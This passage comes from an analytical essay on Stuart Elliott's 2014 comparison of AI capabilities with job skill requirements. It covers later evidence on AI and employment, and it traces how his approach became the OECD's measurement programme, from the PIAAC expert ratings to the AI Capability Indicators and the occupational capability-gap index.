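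The Bureau's projections assume full employment in the final year and technological progress at its historical pace. They therefore could not forecast the disruption Elliott feared, and they are not evidence against him. The Bureau warns that its methods would be unlikely to work if technology advanced much faster than it has before.

Unemployment is also an incomplete measure of displacement, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. The lower rate is therefore weaker support for Taylor than it appears. Retirement can also shrink the labour force, and the monthly figures don't show that AI is the cause.

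### The first signs of an effect from AI

Economists look for an effect specific to AI by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) did this with payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it.

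By June 2026 the gap for young workers had widened to 19%, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Since November 2022, their employment had fallen by 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by 10% in the less exposed ones.

Other studies disagree. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Chandar that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's household survey. It also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had declined roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The decline began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. EconoTimes reported in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, likewise found no clear link between AI use and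 employment in October 2026.

These results may be compatible. Employment could fall sharply among people in their early twenties in certain occupations and still barely show in a survey of the whole workforce. The payroll study also compares workers within the same firms, which makes a general downturn a less likely explanation. The decline it found is probably real, but it is far short of displacing most workers.

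If the effect is real, it differs from what Elliott and his critics led us to expect. Elliott sorted jobs by occupation, but so far workers' age seems to matter just as much. Autor and Thompson predict that AI will lower the pay of junior programmers but may increase their number, because more people will be able to do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, where the adjustment has come mainly through employment rather than pay.

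### Expert reasoning and physical work

Elliott judged that much of the work in science, engineering, law and health care was beyond the computer systems of the time. This is now the most outdated part of his comparison.

Autor and Thompson offer a reason. Programmers once had to specify every step a computer took, so computers struggled with things that people can do but can't put into rules, such as making a compelling argument. AI can now learn such things from examples. In principle, that should also help with physical skills such as riding a bicycle, which people don't learn from written rules.

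AI has improved quickly at office and professional work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. They also cite a 2025 paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, who found that AI could match or outperform up to 47% of industry professionals on a set of economically valuable tasks. A whole job involves more than a fixed set of tasks, but both results are at least a year old, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

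Neither test involves a robot, so neither directly measures how far computers lag in physical work. The growth of construction and food service doesn't show this either, since builders may be in demand for reasons unrelated to robots, and robots may be capable but too expensive. Amazon hopes to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades, according to a newspaper report that Autor and Thompson cite. But that plan spans decades, while the score on SWE-Bench rose from almost nothing to over 70% in a year, so computers have probably advanced faster in expert reasoning than in physical work.

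That casts more doubt on the hopeful part of Elliott's scenario than on the gloomy part. He expected displaced cooks and builders to need jobs in fields such as science, engineering and law. These fields depend on the kind of reasoning that AI has been learning quickly, so a cook who retrained as an engineer might be moving into a job more exposed to AI.

If machines eventually did everything better and more cheaply, neither retraining nor new occupations would help. Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously and conclude, much as Elliott did in 2014, that people would have nothing to sell in exchange for an income and many would lose the purpose that work gives them. They also warn that democracy might not survive if voters came to seem like claimants who contribute nothing, a danger Elliott does not discuss. One of their proposals is to give everyone a share in productive assets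 from birth, so that people would own part of what replaced them. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still work in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050, which are closer to the period Elliott had in mind.

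## How did the essay's approach become a measurement programme at the OECD?

Elliott thought the coming change in work might be too large and too fast for ordinary economic adjustment to absorb, and he ended his 2014 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by asking for better measurement. Anecdotal articles about new machines could not show the full range of what computers can do. He wanted researchers to repeat his comparison once or twice a decade in more detail, covering everything computers can do and everything occupations require. Two years later he ran a similar comparison for the OECD, though it covered only three skills and measured them differently.

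### A test written for adults

The pilot used the Survey of Adult Skills, a test the OECD runs under its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). It covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. People aged 16 to 65 take it, usually at home with an interviewer, and the questions resemble tasks adults do outside school.

In his 2018 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, Elliott described two of the literacy questions. In one, the reader looks at a web page about international telephone calls and says when to use a particular calling code. In the other, the reader looks through search results for books on genetically modified food and picks the one that criticizes the arguments on both sides.

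On PIAAC's five-level scale, the telephone question is at level 3 and the book question is at level 4. Adults also receive a level, the one at which they answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Someone at level 3 will answer more than 90% of level 2 questions correctly, but less than 30% of level 4 questions. In 2012, half of US adults were at level 2 or below, and only 12% were at level 4 or 5.

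For literacy, Elliott asked 11 computer scientists whether a computer could answer each question. They agreed to consider only techniques already demonstrated in research, and to assume that adapting one to the test could take several people about a year and cost at most $1 million. A large company might spend roughly that much to automate a reading task that its staff did often. The experts judged the questions separately, discussed them, and on average put computers near PIAAC level 2. The result stayed the same when Elliott left out the experts with extreme views or the questions on which the experts disagreed.

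Elliott also wanted a reasonable upper bound, so he counted a question as feasible if at least three experts thought so, and he asked three of them what computers would manage in ten years. Both methods put computers close to PIAAC level 3. The two sample questions show why the rating was not higher. A program could nearly answer the telephone question by searching the page for the calling code, but it could not find the right book by searching for a keyword.

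For the three skills together, Elliott (2017) estimated in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* that 62% of workers in OECD countries used them daily with a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% used them daily with higher proficiency, and 25% did not use them daily. These shares almost certainly rest on the upper bound, because about half of adults are at PIAAC level 3 or above in literacy, and a cut-off at level 2 would have left far more than 13% ahead of computers.

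### What the pilot gained and lost

The anchoring tasks in the 2014 essay were single-line descriptions, such as understanding an apartment lease. A PIAAC question comes with the full text that the reader must use, so an expert can work out what a computer would have to do to answer it. Using a panel also partly addressed Kenneth Spenner's complaint that the 2030 study depended on one man's "dead reckoning". Michael Handel, an earlier sceptic of Elliott's work, took part in the review of the test questions. Elliott also thanks David Autor, another earlier sceptic, among the people who commented on the plan or suggested experts.

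The pilot also replaced O*NET's job ratings with the measured proficiency of workers. This avoided the problems that Sanchez and Autor had found in O*NET, but it meant that the pilot measured what workers can do, whereas the essay had estimated what their jobs require. A receptionist at PIAAC level 4 who reads simple emails every day belongs to the 13%, although a computer at level 2 might read those emails well. The pilot's 62% is therefore not a correction of the essay's 81%.

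The pilot left out most of the skills people use at work, including vision, movement, common sense, expert reasoning and social interaction, so it provides almost no information about jobs such as cook or builder. It also could not test Elliott's ratings for vision and movement, which were the most doubtful part of the essay. The results were still expert opinion, since no computer took the test.

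### Can most people learn what computers can't do?

In 2018, Elliott used the pilot to restate his argument. He wrote that an economy can in principle function whatever kinds of work machines leave for people. Early factories replaced craftwork with standardised tasks, which were easier to learn. But if computers leave only harder tasks, the outcome depends on whether most people can acquire the skills that computers lack.

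Elliott doubted that better education could raise adult literacy enough. Finland and Japan do much better than the United States, but only 22% and 23% of their adults are at PIAAC level 4 or 5. Among those with at least a two-year degree, the shares are 36% and 37%. So even if the United States matched the best school systems and sent everyone to college, most adults would probably still be unable to answer the book question reliably. American literacy had also declined since 1994.

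In 2014 Elliott could say only that nobody knew how far training could raise people's skills. These figures give his worry a much firmer basis, at least for reading, but they don't settle the wider question, because displaced workers might turn to other skills. Elliott wrote that if computers have social skills comparable to literacy at PIAAC level 1, most people can still do better, but if their skills are comparable to level 3, few can. He urged policymakers to have researchers find out which is closer to the truth.

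### A larger project and its doubts about job ratings

In 2019, the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation began a larger project, AI and the Future of Skills, led by Elliott. Its purpose is to identify which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI and robots over the next few decades, and what education would let most people develop some of them.

The project's first volume, published in 2021, opens with a chapter by Révai, Staneva and Baret, who criticise earlier studies that rated whole jobs. Experts in those studies often worked from one-line task descriptions that gave little idea of how difficult the tasks were. They had to give each job a single rating even if AI could do half of it. They also needed to understand both AI and job design, which according to Révai and colleagues no expert does. Many studies didn't explain who the experts were or how they reached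 their ratings.

Frey and Osborne are the chapter's main example, but much of the criticism also applies to Elliott's 2014 method, which relied on O*NET's brief descriptions too and reached a single conclusion about each occupation. Elliott alone rated the computers, so agreement between raters could not be checked. He avoided one of the faults, because he never asked anyone whether a computer could do a whole job. He rated the computers and O*NET's analysts had rated the jobs, so neither had to know much about the other's subject.

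Test questions also have problems, such as overfitting, where a system does well on a test but fails at slightly different tasks. The pilot's rules made overfitting more likely, since a team with a year and $1 million could build a program that answered PIAAC questions and did little else.

Tests designed for people also assume abilities that people share. Asking someone to count the objects in a picture tests their counting, for example, but a computer may have more trouble recognising the objects than counting them. The OECD therefore planned to draw on research into animal cognition and child development, where psychologists test basic abilities, as well as on vocational examinations.

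### The test again, just before ChatGPT

The OECD repeated the literacy and numeracy exercise with 15 computer scientists, six of whom had taken part in the pilot, and published the results in 2023. The group's ratings cover AI up to mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By the experts' majority opinion, AI could now answer about 80% of the literacy questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016. This performance was close to PIAAC level 3, and on average 90% of adults in the participating OECD countries are at or below that level. AI reached it about four years earlier than expected by the experts who, in 2016, had forecast roughly this performance for 2026.

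The result for numeracy was less clear, with the OECD putting AI's score at 66% to 73% of questions, depending on how the experts' votes are counted. Some experts imagined a separate program for each kind of question. Others imagined one system that could reason about all of them, and they gave lower ratings, so the disagreement reflected the problem of overfitting. AI's pattern of scores was also unusual for a human, resembling that of adults at PIAAC level 2 on the easy and intermediate questions but adults at level 3 on the hard ones.

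The OECD estimated that 59% of the workforce used literacy daily with a proficiency no better than AI's. For numeracy, the share was between 27% and 44%. The literacy figure is not directly comparable with the pilot's 62%, which covered three skills and had probably already assumed PIAAC level 3, so the slightly lower share does not contradict AI's progress between the two estimates.

The experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026. In 2025 the project team treated it as known that ChatGPT could outperform most students on tests such as PISA, the OECD's assessment of 15-year-olds (OECD, *From PISA to AI*). A test can't measure computers' further progress once they get everything right, so the team needed scales that extended to harder tasks.

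The 2023 study found that even the best countries had given no more than a quarter of their workers the literacy and numeracy to outperform AI. The OECD suggested that schools might do better to teach students to use AI for literacy and numeracy tasks than to teach them to outperform it. This suggestion is close to Timothy Taylor's reply to the essay, and it has the same weakness if AI keeps improving.

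### Nine scales for AI

In June 2025 the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in a trial version. More than 50 experts had helped to develop them over five years. There are nine scales, each with five levels, which are separate from both O*NET levels and PIAAC levels. At indicator level 1 are problems that AI solved long ago, and at indicator level 5 AI can do everything that people can do in that area. The OECD gives these ratings for the most advanced systems of November 2024:

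| Scale | Indicator level | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Understand and produce text and speech in many languages |
| Social interaction | 2 | Detect emotions from tone and context, and adapt slightly |
| Problem solving | 2 | Handle professional problems framed in standard terms |
| Creativity | 3 | Produce valuable work that departs from its training data |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitor its own understanding of familiar material |
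| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalise to new situations, but not learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Cope with some variation in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handle varied shapes in controlled, fairly tidy places |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Do short, simple tasks in mostly static surroundings |

The scales restore vision and movement, which the pilot left out, and add social skills, for which the essay had no separate category. They also set a stricter standard than the essay. Elliott accepted systems that had shown promising results in research, while the indicators require AI to show most aspects of a capability consistently and reliably. This partly addresses Frey and Osborne's worry about robots that succeed in demonstrations but fail in daily use.

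Like the essay, the OECD indicators still rate the best system in each area, which is a weakness because no single system achieves all nine ratings. The creativity rating of 3 came from AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while large language models were typically at 2. On problem solving, older rule-based programs reached 2, and language models were only at 1.

The steps on the scales are also unequal, so the one-step gap in the table between robots and language models doesn't show how far apart they were. The experts disagreed even about how hard it would be to stop language models from making things up. The scale for metacognition places the critical evaluation of knowledge at indicator level 3, while the scale for knowledge places the end of such errors at indicator level 5. We also learn little from the fact that every rating is 2 or 3, because the designers put what AI had achieved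 at the bottom of each scale and what it had not at the top.

Formal tests support some ratings better than others. Researchers have measured language and vision for decades, but they have few accepted tests of creativity or social interaction, so the ratings in those areas rely more on expert judgment. The OECD hopes eventually to commission new tests where none exist.

The ratings are now two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then. They leave out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which the OECD put off until the next edition. The team's finding that AI was well behind humans on every scale describes AI in 2024. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists publications up to May 2026 and mentions no new ratings. Elliott's recommended schedule of once or twice a decade, which the two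 PIAAC exercises roughly kept, is now much too slow. The OECD has since planned regular updates and a monthly survey of experts.

### Back to occupations

In May 2026 the OECD published a measure that compares the indicators with the requirements of occupations, as Elliott compared his four capability areas with O*NET. Its "AI Capability Gap" index shows how far current AI falls short of what each occupation demands. A smaller gap means the occupation is more exposed to AI. The measure covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026).

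Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the total gap between AI capabilities and job requirements is smallest in office and administrative work, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Elliott had put all four within computers' reach in 2014. The gaps are largest where work depends on judgment in context, understanding other people, complex decisions and responsibility, so management is probably less exposed than it was in the essay.

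The agreement is weaker support for Elliott than it seems, because both methods tend to pick out jobs that demand little. Serving food requires modest levels of most abilities, so its total gap will be small even if no robot can get through a crowded restaurant. Elliott's 2014 rule was stricter here, since it excluded an occupation if even one ability was required at a high level.

The OECD does not present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which will also depend on costs, regulation and what firms and societies choose to do. The growth of food service since 2014 supports this caution.

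### How much does the programme owe to the essay?

The OECD's accounts of the project start with the 2016 pilot. In 2023 the OECD called the pilot a "stepping stone", and Révai and colleagues also describe the project as building on it. The introductory chapters of these two publications don't discuss the 2014 essay, and Elliott doesn't mention the essay in the executive summary of his 2017 report. These accounts give no reason to think that the essay persuaded the OECD to start measuring AI.

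Elliott wrote the essay, ran the pilot and manages the project. In 2014 he recommended assessing computers across all the skills used at work and comparing the results with the skills that occupations require. He called for the assessment again in 2017. The indicators are an attempt at that assessment, and the exposure measure adds the comparison with occupations.

But the idea is older than the essay. Elliott had made the same kind of comparison in the 2030 study. The Russell Sage Foundation, which had supported his early research, helped to fund the pilot and hosted the experts' meeting. The OECD had been testing students since 2000 and adults more recently, so testing computers was a natural extension of its work. The essay made public a plan that Elliott already had, and the OECD gave him the staff, experts and test questions to carry it out, so the essay probably did not cause the programme.
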